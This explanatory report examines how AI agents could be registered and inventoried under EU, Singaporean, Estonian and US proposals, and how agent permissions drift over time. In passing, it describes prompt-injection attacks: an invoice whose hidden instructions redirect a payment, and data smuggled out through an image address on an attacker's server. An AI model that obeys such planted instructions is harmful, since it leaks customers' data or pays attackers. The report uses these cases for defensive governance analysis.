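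Nannini and colleagues consider it the provider's basic task to compile a much more detailed list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A provider would need such a list to work out which laws apply to its agent, whether or not the public sees it. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the act's requirements. Their paper predates the final amendments, but its argument concerns the substance of those requirements more than the dates.

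### The AI Agent Index

Academic researchers have compiled a register of agents without company filings. The first AI Agent Index, by Casper and colleagues in 2025, covered 67 systems. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a new edition published by Staufer, Feng and colleagues in February 2026, covers 30 prominent products, including chat assistants that can use tools, browser agents and agents for business tasks. The researchers worked mainly from public documents and invited developers to correct their entries.

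Developers revealed much more about what their agents could do than about how safe they were. For 25 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about third-party testing. Developers had disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that operated with especially high autonomy. Some developers publish tests of the underlying model, but these may not reveal what happens once the model can send emails or make payments.

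A developer that discloses no testing may still have done some, since companies may keep results private for commercial or security reasons. The index can still reveal gaps that might not be visible in a register written by the companies, because the researchers ask the same questions about every product and record when they find no answer. The furniture shop could use the index to compare suppliers, but its customers could not learn from it which mailboxes the shop's agent reads, because the index describes products and the shop chose those settings itself.

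## Proposals to register AI agents

Singapore is building a register specifically for AI agents, Estonia's cabinet has approved a bill to create one, and a US senator has drafted a bill for another. Only Singapore's register would list each agent's permissions and activity, so it comes closest to an agent inventory. Estonia's register is mainly meant to link an agent to the person it acts for, and the US draft concerns which agents online platforms can trust.

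| Plan | Agents covered | What the register would hold | Problem it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's registry | Agents for about 150,000 public officers | Owner, permissions and activity | Internal oversight | Under construction |
| Estonia's agent code | At first, one agent per individual | A code linked to a person | Attribution to a person | Cabinet approved the bill on 12 November 2026 |
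| Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act | Agents that count as trusted | A list of those agents | Access to platforms | Draft |

Britain is at an earlier stage. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner, issued a call for evidence on agents in October 2026. The call creates no duty to register anything.

### Singapore's registry for public officers

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, is building its agent registry for the government's own workforce. The owner field names a person the agency can ask when an agent misbehaves. When that person changes jobs, the agency has a reason to reassign the agent.

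The fields for permissions and activity are most useful together. Suppose an officer's agent may read three databases but has used only one in six months of recorded activity. The government could withdraw access to the other two without disturbing the officer's work. It could not make this decision from an Article 30 record, which has no field for the agent's access or its use.

If officers type an agent's permissions into the registry, it will hold declared permissions, with the same errors that Dutch auditors found in the ministries' records. If software copies the permissions from the systems that issue access tokens, they will be closer to the effective permissions. A government that employs the officers and controls many of the systems they use is well placed to automate this copying. An outside authority would have to ask each company for its tokens and logs.

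Once the registry is running, the number of permissions agencies withdraw because of it would be better evidence of its effect than the number of registered agents, which would mostly reflect how popular agents are.

### Warner's register of trusted agents

Senator Mark Warner's draft would have the US Federal Trade Commission register trusted agents. Online shops cannot easily tell a customer's shopping agent from software that copies prices or tests stolen credit cards, so their simplest defence is to block all of these programs. With an official register, they could admit registered agents and continue to block the rest.

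A shop dealing with an AI agent would need to know whether the agent is on the register and whether the program contacting it really is that agent. It would not particularly need to know which mailboxes the agent reads for its user. A register can therefore work well for platforms and still be a poor inventory, much like the EU AI Act database, which describes a product but not each customer's settings.

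A mistake in such a register could also do more damage than a mistake in an internal record. Thousands of websites might let an agent in because it is on a list of trusted agents, whereas an incomplete Article 30 entry does not give an agent access to anything. The FTC would have to check agents before listing them and remove them quickly when something went wrong.

### Estonia's agent code

Estonia has published the most about its plan, and has changed it several times. The Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*, the prime minister's announcement in June 2026, said that without such identities, people who want an AI assistant to act for them may have to give it access to all their rights, services and data. The government wanted people to be able to restrict an agent to, for example, viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up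 a payment or acting within a financial limit.

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, describes Estonia's plan for AI agents in *Built for Delegation* (2026). He writes that it extends the systems Estonians already use for identity and delegated authority to software that acts for them. The plan gives agents neither new rights nor legal personhood, according to Ilves, who objected to the reading in a Bloomberg headline about legal rights for bots.

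The economy ministry gave more detail in a statement on 24 September (Tähismaa, 2026, *Ministeerium*). Registration would be voluntary and open to Estonian citizens, people with a right to live in Estonia, and e-residents (foreigners to whom Estonia has issued a digital identity). Everything an agent did would be linked to the person who put it to use. That person might, for example, let the agent pay bills of up to €100 and confirm larger ones personally. A bank could add its own limits, and any service could refuse to deal with agents.

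The ministry is preparing three trials. In one, an agent would summarise a person's blood tests from the past ten years, using data from the national Health Insurance Fund. In another, it would file VAT and payroll tax returns. In the third, it would have limited rights to pay bills through a bank. The state's Information System Authority (RIA) would build the technical part, so that services could check whom an agent was acting for.

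By late October the government had narrowed the plan. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), summarizing a report by the public broadcaster ERR, reports that the initial version let both individuals and companies register agents, and each person could register several. Under the narrower plan, only individuals will be able to register at first, with one agent each, and the government will assess the results before going further.

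The furniture shop could not register its refund agent, because the shop is a company. Someone who uses one program for taxes and another for bills could register only one of them. These limits also make the tax trial harder to explain, since VAT and payroll returns are mostly filed by companies and employers. The trial could still work if the agent acts for an individual who already has authority to file for a company, but the code would then identify only that individual, and another system would have to record the link to the company.

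### What the Estonian code would leave out

The register would store the code and its link to a person, so authorities could find out whose agent had acted. The published descriptions do not mention a list of the agent's tools or the recipients of its data. The user's limits come closest to declared permissions, but a bank could store a €100 limit without the register holding it.

In the blood test trial, when the agent requests ten years of results, the Health Insurance Fund could use the code to identify whose agent it is, and the Fund's own systems could record which results it handed over. But the agent might then send the results to an outside company that runs the model, perhaps in another country, and save the summary in an online folder that the person shares with a relative. Tracing those steps would require the agent's runtime log. An inventory entry would at least have to name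 the company and the folder.

This gap is less serious for a person's own data than for other people's. Someone who sends their own blood tests to an AI company has chosen to do so, even if carelessly. The Estonian register would do little for the people the Irish Data Protection Commission was worried about, the friends and colleagues whose messages an agent reads.

### The objections from Estonian experts

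The economy ministry allowed twelve days for comments on its draft. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised the draft, while other ministries stayed silent, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), a report in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia. According to Daily Baltic, only the State Chancellery gave its approval within the twelve days, and none of the ministries did.

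The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. Its eleven pages of comments called the draft incomplete and contradictory and said the ministry had not prepared it adequately. Cybernetica warned that the draft could be dangerous as written and recommended that ministries not approve it in that form.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at the company, told ERR that registration alone does not make an agent secure. The agent would also have to prove its identity and sign about as securely as a person does with an Estonian ID card or its mobile equivalents. A less secure agent with broad authority from its user could weaken the security of the whole system.

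Stating a code would not prove an agent's identity, because any program that knew the code could pretend to be that agent, just as a thief can copy a number plate. A common solution is a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature with a public key from the register. An Estonian ID card keeps the private key in its chip, and the holder must enter a PIN before the card signs. But nobody is present to enter a PIN when an agent pays bills overnight, so software would need access to the agent's key, and an intruder who got into that software might be able to use it too.

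Even with good keys, an agent could make a payment its user never wanted. For example, an invoice might contain hidden instructions to pay a different account. If the agent followed them, the signature would be valid and the register would correctly identify the user, but the bank would still have to work out whether that person had authorised the payment. Teige (2026), in *Estonia’s Code for AI*, likewise considers authorisation the harder question behind the proposal.

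Experts also doubted that the plan would achieve its aims. One weakness is that registration is voluntary, so a bank can identify an agent by its valid code but can't conclude from a missing code that a human is acting. People who have already given an agent their password or card details can carry on as before, and their agents will continue to look like them. The code would reliably distinguish people from agents only if services also found and blocked unregistered agents, or if nearly everyone had a good reason to register.

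Economy minister Liina Vahtras replied that the codes would not give agents their own identities, and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply addresses the fear that software would become a new kind of legal person, but it is hard to reconcile with the government's earlier publicity, which had promised "digital identities for AI agents". It also does not answer Ansper's point, because a service needs proof of who is acting whether the code counts as an identity or a label.

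The limits Vahtras described in September are a better answer. If a thief took over an agent that could pay no more than €100, the victim would probably lose less than if the thief had the victim's own login. The limits may also give some users a good reason to register. But they protect users only if the bank enforces the limit on every payment and also caps the total. Without a cap on the total, an intruder could make a hundred payments of €99, and the code itself would not stop any of them.

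The cabinet approved the bill on 12 November, but parliament still has to pass it. According to Teige, it would amend the Public Information Act. Деловые ведомости's *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026) reported that supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a PR stunt.

Some of the technical work will take much longer. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a €1 million project that runs from May 2026 to April 2028. It will test how agents cooperate, how a service can check their permissions and what evidence their actions leave. It is also meant to show where a person must approve or sign. The analysis and testing are meant to inform the detailed design. The project covers much of what Ansper asked for, as well as the evidence of actions that the code leaves out, but the law could be in force well before the project produces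 results.

### Identifiers and activity logs

Researchers proposed more detailed arrangements before these governments did. *Visibility into AI Agents*, a 2024 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, considers three ways to learn who uses agents, and where, why and how they use them: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows others that an agent is involved and can carry information about it. Monitoring may catch a problem as it happens, and a log lets someone reconstruct it afterwards.

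A second paper from 2024, *IDs for AI Systems*, by Chan, Noam Kolt and others, would give an identifier to each instance of a system, such as a single chat session. This is much more specific than a code for each person. If the refund agent handled 300 customers in a day and sent one of them another customer's address, the Estonian approach would lead an investigator to the agent's user, while an instance identifier could lead to the conversation where it happened. The authors think such identifiers are most justified where a system can have a large effect on the world, for example by making payments or contacting people.

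Recording this much detail creates a privacy risk. A full log of the refund agent's work would contain the customers' emails, so the shop would hold another copy of the personal data it is supposed to protect. *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses this risk and the power that such information could give to whoever collects it. A central register of everything agents do would attract thieves and be a powerful tool for surveillance. It would be safer for each organisation to keep its own logs and for an authority to ask for them after an incident, although an organisation could lose or alter them.

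In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), legal scholar Kolt explains why AI agents are difficult to oversee. Economists and lawyers have long studied the problems that arise when one person acts for another, knows more than that person and has discretion over how to do the job. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and enforcement. Kolt argues that these may work badly for AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. For example, an employee could not read every action of an agent that makes ten thousand tool calls a day. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure, with visibility as one of its principles.

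### Checking the register at the moment of action

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes connecting the register to an agent's actions. An organisation would register each agent as a legal object tied to at least one identified person or company. A machine-readable legal document would be cryptographically attached to the entry, and software would evaluate the document each time the agent acts.

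If the refund agent's document allowed refunds of up to €100 but no other action involving payment details, the payment company's software could check the document and refuse when the agent tried to change a customer's bank account. An ordinary register entry cannot block an action. But somebody would have to translate the shop's intentions into rules, which is easy for an amount of money and much harder for an instruction such as "treat customers fairly". Some clauses in the design have fixed answers, but others require software to interpret meaning, which it can get wrong.

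The paper mainly argues that current protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical authorisation, but not whether anyone validly granted it that authority or who is legally responsible. When the employee at the furniture shop ticked the box for all mailboxes, the agent's token was valid, but the shop had never decided to let the agent read staff emails. An entry recording who approved each permission, and when, would help to expose the mistake even without the rest of the design.

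The proposal relies on wide participation. Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits, and they leave a threat model and empirical validation as open questions. They recommend that organisations admit only registered agents, which would put commercial pressure on others to register. They also believe that most organisations already contain unapproved agents, often without the directors' knowledge. A register that relies on owners to report their agents would miss these.

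Directors may have a reason to look for unapproved agents anyway. The paper argues, from company law in several countries, that directors must take reasonable steps to inform themselves about the company's affairs and ought to foresee harm from unapproved agents. If courts agree, a company without an inventory could be in a weak position after an accident, even where no law requires one. That would give directors an incentive to find and control agents, whereas a company could meet a specific filing duty just by filing entries.

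### Legal protection as a reward

Kevin Werbach, a professor of legal studies at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, proposes a tiered system that offers legal protection in return for registration. The protection could make a voluntary register more attractive than Estonia's, particularly to companies that worry about being sued over an agent's mistakes.

The reward for registering is worth only as much as the liability it removes. A shop that expects to pay nothing when its agent leaks a customer's address has little reason to register, but it would have a strong reason under strict liability, which would make it pay for the harm even if it had been careful. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could discourage companies from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. Protection for registered agents might soften that effect,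 but someone else would then bear part of the loss, quite possibly the customer whose address the agent leaked.

If a company earned protection just by filing an entry, the law would reward vague entries like those in the Irish sweep. If the company lost protection whenever the entry was materially wrong at the time of the accident, it would have a financial reason to correct the entry each time the agent gained a tool. The injured customer's lawyers would also have a reason to compare the entry with the agent's access tokens and runtime log, a check that regulators have seldom made for Article 30 records.

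## An Article 30 entry written for an AI agent

An organisation can fill in every field of an Article 30 record correctly and still reveal very little about what its AI agent can do. The record has fields for the data an agent reads and the recipients it sends data to, but none for actions such as paying out money. An entry for the furniture shop's refund agent shows how much an agent inventory would have to add.

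### The Spanish authority's advice

In February 2026, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published a 71-page guide to agents, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*. Nannini and colleagues describe it as the first guidance from an EU supervisory authority to focus on how agents are built rather than on AI outputs. AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing personal data, never as a purpose in itself, so the shop's purpose is to settle refund claims whether an employee or an agent does the work.

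AEPD says an organisation that replaces its existing means of processing personal data with an agent must update its record of processing. The organisation should check whether the change affects the categories of personal data, the recipients, transfers to other countries, retention periods or the general description of security measures. The law sets a minimum content for the record but no maximum, so AEPD lets each organisation decide what else to record about its agents. It recommends including the record in the process catalogue that the organisation uses for quality control.

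The British regulator, the ICO, also encourages fuller records. Its *Should we document anything else?* suggests adding links to processor contracts and the location of the data, and its checklist also mentions impact assessments and data breaches. An organisation may therefore turn its Article 30 record into an agent inventory, but Article 30 does not require this.

The law firm Osborne Clarke and the AEPD differ slightly on how much an agent changes. Osborne Clarke's *AEPD guidance on agentic AI and data protection* (2026) concludes that adding an agent will often be a genuine change in data processing, which means reassessing compliance. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that takes over travel bookings from an employee and queries the same services. It considers this the same processing, with no need for a new legal basis. But it wants a new round of risk management whenever an organisation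 adds an agent, because the agent changes at least the nature of the processing.

### The entry before and after the agent

Suppose the shop's employees used to settle refund claims. They read customers' emails in the support queue, looked up the orders, paid refunds through the payment company's website and replied through an outside email delivery provider. If a carrier had damaged the goods, they sent it photographs and claimed compensation. The agent now does this work. It also searches the web, for example to check whether a manufacturer has recalled a lamp, and it uses a model run by an American company.

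The table fills in the seven fields of Article 30(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* for this invented shop.

| Field | With employees | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Controller and contacts | The shop's name, address, telephone number and email address; no joint controller or data protection officer | Unchanged |
| (b) Purposes | Deciding and paying refund claims on online orders | Unchanged |
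| (c) People and data | Customers and people they mention; names, contact details, orders, payment references, messages and photographs; occasionally health data | Unchanged |
| (d) Categories of recipients | Payment companies, email delivery providers, carriers | The same, plus AI model companies and web search companies |
| (e) Transfers outside the EU | None | United States |
| (f) Time limits for erasure | Messages and photographs: two years; order and refund records: seven years | The same, plus stored notes on past cases: 30 days; activity logs: six months |
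| (g) Security measures | Encrypted connections, individual accounts, staff training | The same, plus restricted software access and employee approval of larger refunds |

The health data in field (c) come from the customers. A customer returning an armchair, for example, may explain that she bought it after a hip operation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission warns that an agent with access to health data poses significant risks to people's rights, but the entry in field (c) is the same whether an employee or an agent reads the message.

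Adding the agent changes four of the seven fields, and a shop that updated them would have done what the AEPD asks. But the new entry would be just as accurate if an employee pasted customers' messages into a chatbot, searched the web and paid every refund herself, so an inspector could not tell from it that software can now pay refunds without supervision.

### What an inventory would add

An inventory entry would start with the agent's tools. Read access lets the agent look at something, and write access lets it make changes.

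| Tool | Rights | What leaves the shop | Limit, and what enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Read; mark as settled | Message text, to the model company | Refund queue only; the ticket system |
| Order database | Read | Order details, to the model company | One order at a time, by order number; the database |
| Payment service | Write: make refunds | Payment reference and amount, to the payment company | Original payment method only; the payment service |
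| Web search | Read | Search terms, to the search company | Product and manufacturer names only; a filter outside the model |
| Email | Send | Address and reply, to the delivery provider and the customer | Address on the order only; the email system |
| Delivery-claims agent | Call | Order number and photographs, to the carrier | Damage in transit only; the other agent's software |

The entry also needs some information about the agent as a whole.

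| Item | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Accountable owner | The head of customer service, by name, and a deputy |
| Model and version | The supplier, the model, its exact version and the version of the shop's instructions |
| Credentials | One access token per tool, with its scopes, issuer and expiry date, but never the token itself |
| Spending limit | €100 per refund and €1,000 per day; the payment service enforces both |
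| Approval points | An employee decides refunds above €100, second claims on the same order and all refusals |
| Memory | Notes on product faults for 30 days, without names or order numbers; other agents cannot read them |
| Other agents | The delivery-claims agent, which cannot use the refund agent's tokens |

The last column of the tools table matters because an instruction to the model is a weak limit. Nannini and colleagues point out that telling a model "do not delete files" is not a security control. The model may ignore it, particularly if an attacker has hidden other instructions in the material it reads. They recommend giving the agent an interface that does not offer the forbidden action. The shop's refund limit is similar because the payment service refuses any larger amount, whatever the model requests. If someone tricked the agent into paying false claims, the shop would lose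 at most €1,000 a day. The limit on web searches is less reliable because a filter has to recognise personal data in free text and will sometimes miss it.

Several of the other items follow advice in the Spanish guide. AEPD recommends short-lived credentials, and that agents pass privileges to each other only in flows the organisation has defined in advance. It also suggests human approval before irreversible actions, such as sending messages or making payments. A shop that followed those examples strictly would have an employee approve every email the agent writes, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent. AEPD does allow limits based on amount, such as requiring approval only for purchases above a certain sum.

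The refund agent has no tool for contacting a carrier, but it can ask the delivery-claims agent to send one a photograph. Its effective permissions therefore include part of what the delivery-claims agent can do. The shop should link the two agents' entries, because an employee who checks only the refund agent's tokens will miss this route.

### Where the two records do not match

An Article 30 record is organized by the purpose of processing, whereas an inventory lists systems. AEPD notes that one agent can serve several processing activities, and that one activity can combine agents, other software and people. If the refund agent also began to answer delivery questions and sign customers up for a newsletter, the shop would describe the agent's work in three entries of the record. A manager who wanted to know everything the agent could do would have to find and combine all three. It would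 be simpler to keep one inventory entry per agent, with a reference number that each related entry in the record repeats. If the shop instead listed the agent's tools in each entry of the record, it would have to correct the same list in three places.

The record also covers only personal data. An agent that reorders lamps from a wholesaler might read only stock levels and prices, so it could order €50,000 worth of lamps by mistake without ever needing an Article 30 entry. The Spanish guide also excludes such agents, giving the example of a group of agents that looks for anomalies in stock market data. This is the right boundary for a data protection authority, but a law that simply extended Article 30 to agents would leave out the same agents.

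Recipients are a smaller problem. The record may list "web search companies" without naming one, but AEPD still expects the shop, as controller, to document the data flows, identify the third party behind each system and determine that party's role under data protection law. If an agent brings in additional recipients, the shop must also tell people who they are. The shop therefore needs the names anyway and could keep them in the inventory.

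A fixed list of recipients works only if the agent can't choose new ones. Keivan Navaie, a Lancaster University professor and former adviser to the British regulator, gives an invented example in an article for IAPP. A user asks an assistant to arrange a follow-up appointment with a doctor. The assistant sends the doctor's last message to an external summarising service, and an Italian phrase to a translation service outside the European Economic Area. It then finds a discharge note that mentions diabetes, and it labels the mailbox "endocrinology". After this one request, the organisation's record could be wrong about recipients, transfers and categories of data.

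Navaie proposes keeping a trace of every run, showing each tool call and where the data went, and a registry that determines while the agent is running whether an outside company is acting as a controller or a processor. This can change during a run, since the same company might be a processor for one call and use the data for its own purposes in the next. Software could apply such a registry quickly, but somebody would first have to settle the legal rules, which Navaie suggests doing in the contracts. The refund agent uses one search company and one email provider, so a list of names and roles is probably enough.

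The most serious mismatch is that an Article 30 entry has no equivalent for an agent's actions, which are its calls to other programs. What the agent reads fits fairly well under categories of data, and what it sends fits under recipients and transfers. Suppose the payment service offers one tool that checks whether a refund has arrived and another that makes refunds, and only the second can cost the shop money. Both might send the same payment reference to the same company, so the Article 30 entry would be identical for an agent with either tool.

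Tool calls that read information can also send it. Each web search, for example, sends the words of the query to the search company. AEPD describes calls to tools and internet services as partial outputs that users may not notice. It also describes an attack in which hidden instructions make an agent collect confidential data and add them to the web address of an image on the attacker's server. When the agent tries to load the image, the data arrive in the server's log. If the shop's search tool could open any web page, its "read" right would in practice let it send data anywhere. The tools table therefore has a separate column for what leaves the shop.

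### Can the list of actions be exhaustive?

Nannini and colleagues want the provider's list of an agent's external actions to be exhaustive. For each tool, the provider asks four questions to find out which EU laws apply:

- Does it process personal data?
- Does it work with a connected product, such as a smart thermostat, or a related service?
- Does it publish or moderate content on a platform?
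- Does it operate in a regulated sector?

The refund agent handles personal data in tickets, orders, refunds, emails and delivery claims, and in any web search query that contains someone's details. The answer to the questions about connected products and platforms is no, because the shop sells ordinary lamps and publishes nothing through the agent. The payment tool needs a closer look because the paper links payment services to a separate EU directive.

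These answers are useful to a lawyer but not much help in judging how much harm the agent could do. They would be the same whether its refund limit was €100 or €50,000. The questions also leave out a point the paper makes elsewhere, that an agent reading emails may come under the ePrivacy Directive, the EU law on confidential communications. An organisation that wanted to control its agents would have to add questions about limits, reversibility and approval.

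The inventory can list all six of the refund agent's tools in six rows, but it cannot list everything the agent might do with them. If an agent can choose any of *k* tools at each of *n* steps, there are up to *k*ⁿ possible sequences. Six tools allow 7,776 sequences of five steps and about 60 million sequences of ten. The formula ignores the content of each call, so it counts a refund of €5 and one of €95 as the same step. Nannini and colleagues use it to argue that nobody can fully test such an agent before deployment.

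But many of those sequences carry the same risk, so the shop can check the dangerous combinations without listing every path. Two of the refund agent's tools, tickets and orders, bring in customers' data. The other four can pass data to an outsider. Pairing each of the two with each of the four gives eight combinations, which an employee could review in an afternoon. The employee might notice, for instance, that the agent can copy part of a ticket into a web search. The review would miss problems that need three or more tools, but it would cover the simplest ways to leak a customer's address.

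Even a list of six tools can hide a very large number of possible actions. An email tool with no restriction on addresses takes up one row but can reach anyone. The shop has made that row more informative by limiting the tool to the address on the order. The shop can also list every category of person the agent affects, but not every individual, since a customer may mention a neighbour or the person who received the lamp as a gift.

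The list of tools stays complete only if the agent cannot use anything missing from it. The AEPD suggests a catalogue of approved services and their versions that also serves as a whitelist. This would block calls to unapproved services, including any the model has made up. If the shop's software took the whitelist directly from the inventory, a forgotten tool would fail on first use and somebody would have to add it. Without such a link, the inventory is sure to be complete only on the day someone checks it, and the problem is worse for agents that look for new tools while they run.

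### When the refund agent needs an impact assessment

The AEPD accepts that agents are a new technology but does not think every agent therefore needs a data protection impact assessment. Whether one is needed depends on the processing and the type of agent. If the shop already had an assessment for its refund process, it would have to review that assessment before letting the agent take over.

The agent described in the tables does not clearly fall under any of the three cases in which the law always requires an assessment, partly because an employee makes every decision to refuse. A cautious shop would probably still write an assessment.

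The answer would be clearer if the agent gave each customer a fraud score based on past orders and complaints, then refused claims or closed accounts on that basis. The rule on automated evaluation of people, reproduced in GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)*, would then apply if the decisions had legal or similarly significant effects. Under AEPD's test, significant effects include a lasting impact on someone, or their exclusion or discrimination. Closing an account might qualify. Refusing €60 for a lamp probably wouldn't on its own, although a customer with a statutory right to the money could argue that the refusal had a legal effect.

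Having an employee confirm the refusals would not necessarily remove the duty to carry out an assessment. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The rule on assessments does not contain that word, so it can also cover a decision that an employee makes based on the agent's score. A much larger shop selling mobility aids might need an assessment for a different reason, because its tickets could contain health data on a large scale.

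The assessment would add reasons to the inventory entry. The tables record that the agent can search the web, but the assessment has to explain why it needs to, what could go wrong and whether the shop could manage without it. It would cover the same questions for the agent's memory. AEPD warns that if a customer service agent stores personal details from past cases in a shared memory, other customers may be able to extract them with carefully written messages. The shop reduces this risk by removing names, but the notes may not be useful enough to justify keeping them.

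The most important result would probably come from what AEPD calls the Rule of 2. It began in 2021 as a rule for browser security, and Nannini and colleagues report that Meta published a version for agents in October 2025. Under the rule, an agent working without human supervision should do at most two of three things: process uncontrolled input, access sensitive information and act automatically. AEPD presents this as a minimum requirement that organisations must never breach. The refund agent does all three for claims under €100, because it reads messages from strangers, looks up customers' orders and then pays without asking anyone. The guide advises keeping agents that take uncontrolled input and act automatically away from personal data altogether, so access to one order at a time would still go against its advice, even if the shop could argue that such access is fairly restricted.

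The shop could bring the agent within the rule in several ways, each of which would change the entry:

- An employee could approve every refund and email. The tools would stay the same, but the shop would save much less working time.
- Customers could choose the fault from a list on a web form instead of writing freely. The shop would also have to check photographs for hidden instructions and give up web search, because a web page is uncontrolled input too.
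- Ordinary software could remove personal details from each ticket, pass only the product, price and fault to the agent, and add the customer's address to the reply afterwards. The agent would lose its access to the order database, but the software might overlook a name in the text.

A small shop might well decide that an occasional product recall does not justify giving the agent web search, and use the form instead. If the shop kept the first version of the entry, an inspector could see that it had removed a tool because of the assessment, and could check the agent's tokens to confirm the removal.

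## Keeping an inventory current when permissions change

The refund agent's inventory entry can become wrong even if no one at the furniture shop changes anything, because other companies run the agent's tools and some of its access depends on other people's rights. If its permissions changed once a month and the shop corrected the entry once a year, the entry would be wrong about 92% of the time. Software can prevent much of this error, but every method misses some agents or some changes. Even an up-to-date entry doesn't record the order in which the agent uses its permissions, which can determine whether it leaks a customer's address.

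### How declared and effective permissions drift apart

An MCP server can change its tools at any time. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, allows the list to change over time and to vary with the access token that the agent presents. Suppose the payment company adds its tool for changing bank details. The refund agent's software learns of it in these steps:

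1. The payment company's server should send a notice that its list has changed, but the specification only recommends this. The notice does not include the change itself.
2. The agent's software receives the notice only if it has subscribed to notices of this type, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026).
3. Otherwise, the software discovers the tool when it next fetches the list. Since July 2026, each list has had to carry a time limit for treating it as fresh, which is five minutes in the specification's own example.

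None of this involves the shop's inventory. The opposite error is also possible, because an agent can have fewer tools than its server offers. In *MCP*, a thread on the user forum of the coding tool Cursor, users complained that the program did not act on such notices during a session.

An agent can gain scopes while it works. Suppose the refund agent may only read support tickets, and it tries to merge two of them. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server rejects the request and specifies the missing scope, here the right to edit tickets. The agent's software adds this scope to those it has already requested, asks for a new token that covers them all, and tries again. If an employee approves, the agent can edit tickets from then on.

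The software merges new scopes with existing ones because the agent would otherwise lose its right to read tickets when it gained the right to edit them. Requesting scopes one at a time is also safer than requesting them all at the start. But the procedure has no step for giving up a scope after the merge, so it can only add to the token's scopes. An inventory entry written on the agent's first day would omit every scope that employees approved later.

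An agent that acts for an employee usually has that employee's access rights. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, points out that the person consents once, when granting the token, but the agent may still be acting on that consent hundreds of calls later. Suppose the head of customer service lets an agent read every file she can open. If the shop later gives her access to the personnel folder for a hiring round, the agent may be able to open it too. Neither the token nor its scope has changed, so an employee who checked them against the inventory would find no discrepancy.

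Programs on an employee's own computer are even harder to track. Local MCP servers take their credentials from the computer's settings rather than using the authorization procedure. *ProbeID* (2026), a study that called the same MCP tools repeatedly for more than two months, recorded a related case in which a change on the computer altered a file server's list of accessible directories, though the server itself stayed the same.

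A change to one agent's permissions also affects the agents that can delegate to it. For example, the refund agent can ask the delivery-claims agent to contact a carrier. If someone gives the delivery-claims agent a tool for emailing any address, the refund agent can now reach any address indirectly, although its own configuration hasn't changed. If ten agents can call the delivery-claims agent, this one change makes eleven inventory entries wrong, including the delivery-claims agent's own.

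### How often tools change

In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, which anyone can publish to. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 51% had changed their description, software packages or internet address between versions. About 41% had at least one change that left every identifier the same, such as a rewritten description.

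The most worrying group is the 370 servers that had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most were routine migrations, but an agent's software isn't notified of the move and cannot distinguish it from a takeover. If the shop's entry listed such a server by name, the entry would look correct while customers' data went to a different machine, possibly one owned by a different company.

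The 51% figure covers only servers with several versions; across the whole registry, 21% had changed. Most of these servers are obscure, with a median of one star on the code-sharing site GitHub, so a large payment company's tools may be more stable. But the registry does not record tool definitions, so the census could not detect a new tool for changing bank details.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, traced the version histories of 515 servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools by the latest version and removed another 22.1%. These figures compare each server's first and latest versions, regardless of the time between them, so they do not give a monthly rate. They also tested remotely hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. When a server stops working, the inventory still lists a permission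 that the agent can no longer use. This does not harm customers, but staff may stop trusting an inventory full of such entries.

A tool's behaviour can also change without a change in version number. Across the 16 servers in *ProbeID*, seven tools began responding differently to identical requests, although no recorded server version changed. One of them reported current conditions, which are supposed to change, so a different response is not necessarily a fault.

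Unused permissions are harder to measure because a researcher needs both an agent's tokens and its logs, and companies rarely share either. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for over-broad scopes. The scanner flagged 0.88% of the servers, but a manual check confirmed only 10 of 42 flags, which reduces the estimate to 0.21%. This low figure covers only one kind of programming fault and excludes mistakes in customers' own settings, such as granting access to all mailboxes.

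### A simple model of staleness

Suppose changes to an agent's permissions arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the organisation corrects the entry at regular intervals of length T. The probability that the entry is still right at time t after a correction is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval and subtracting the result from 1 gives the average share of entries that are out of date:

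1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

The table applies this formula to an invented average of one change per agent per month. In the middle column, every agent changes equally often. In the right-hand column, one agent in ten changes ten times a month and the others never change, which gives the same total.

| Time between corrections | Out of date if all agents change equally often | Out of date if a tenth of the agents make all the changes |
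|---|---|---|
| One year | 92% | 10% |
| Three months | 68% | 10% |
| One month | 37% | 9% |
| One week | 11% | 6% |
| One day | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The model assumes that changes are independent, that no change reverses an earlier one, and that each correction is complete and immediate. It counts an entry as out of date after any change, whether a server's owner has reworded a description or added the power to change bank details. The rates of an agent's tools add up, so six tools that each change twice a year are enough to produce an average of one change a month.

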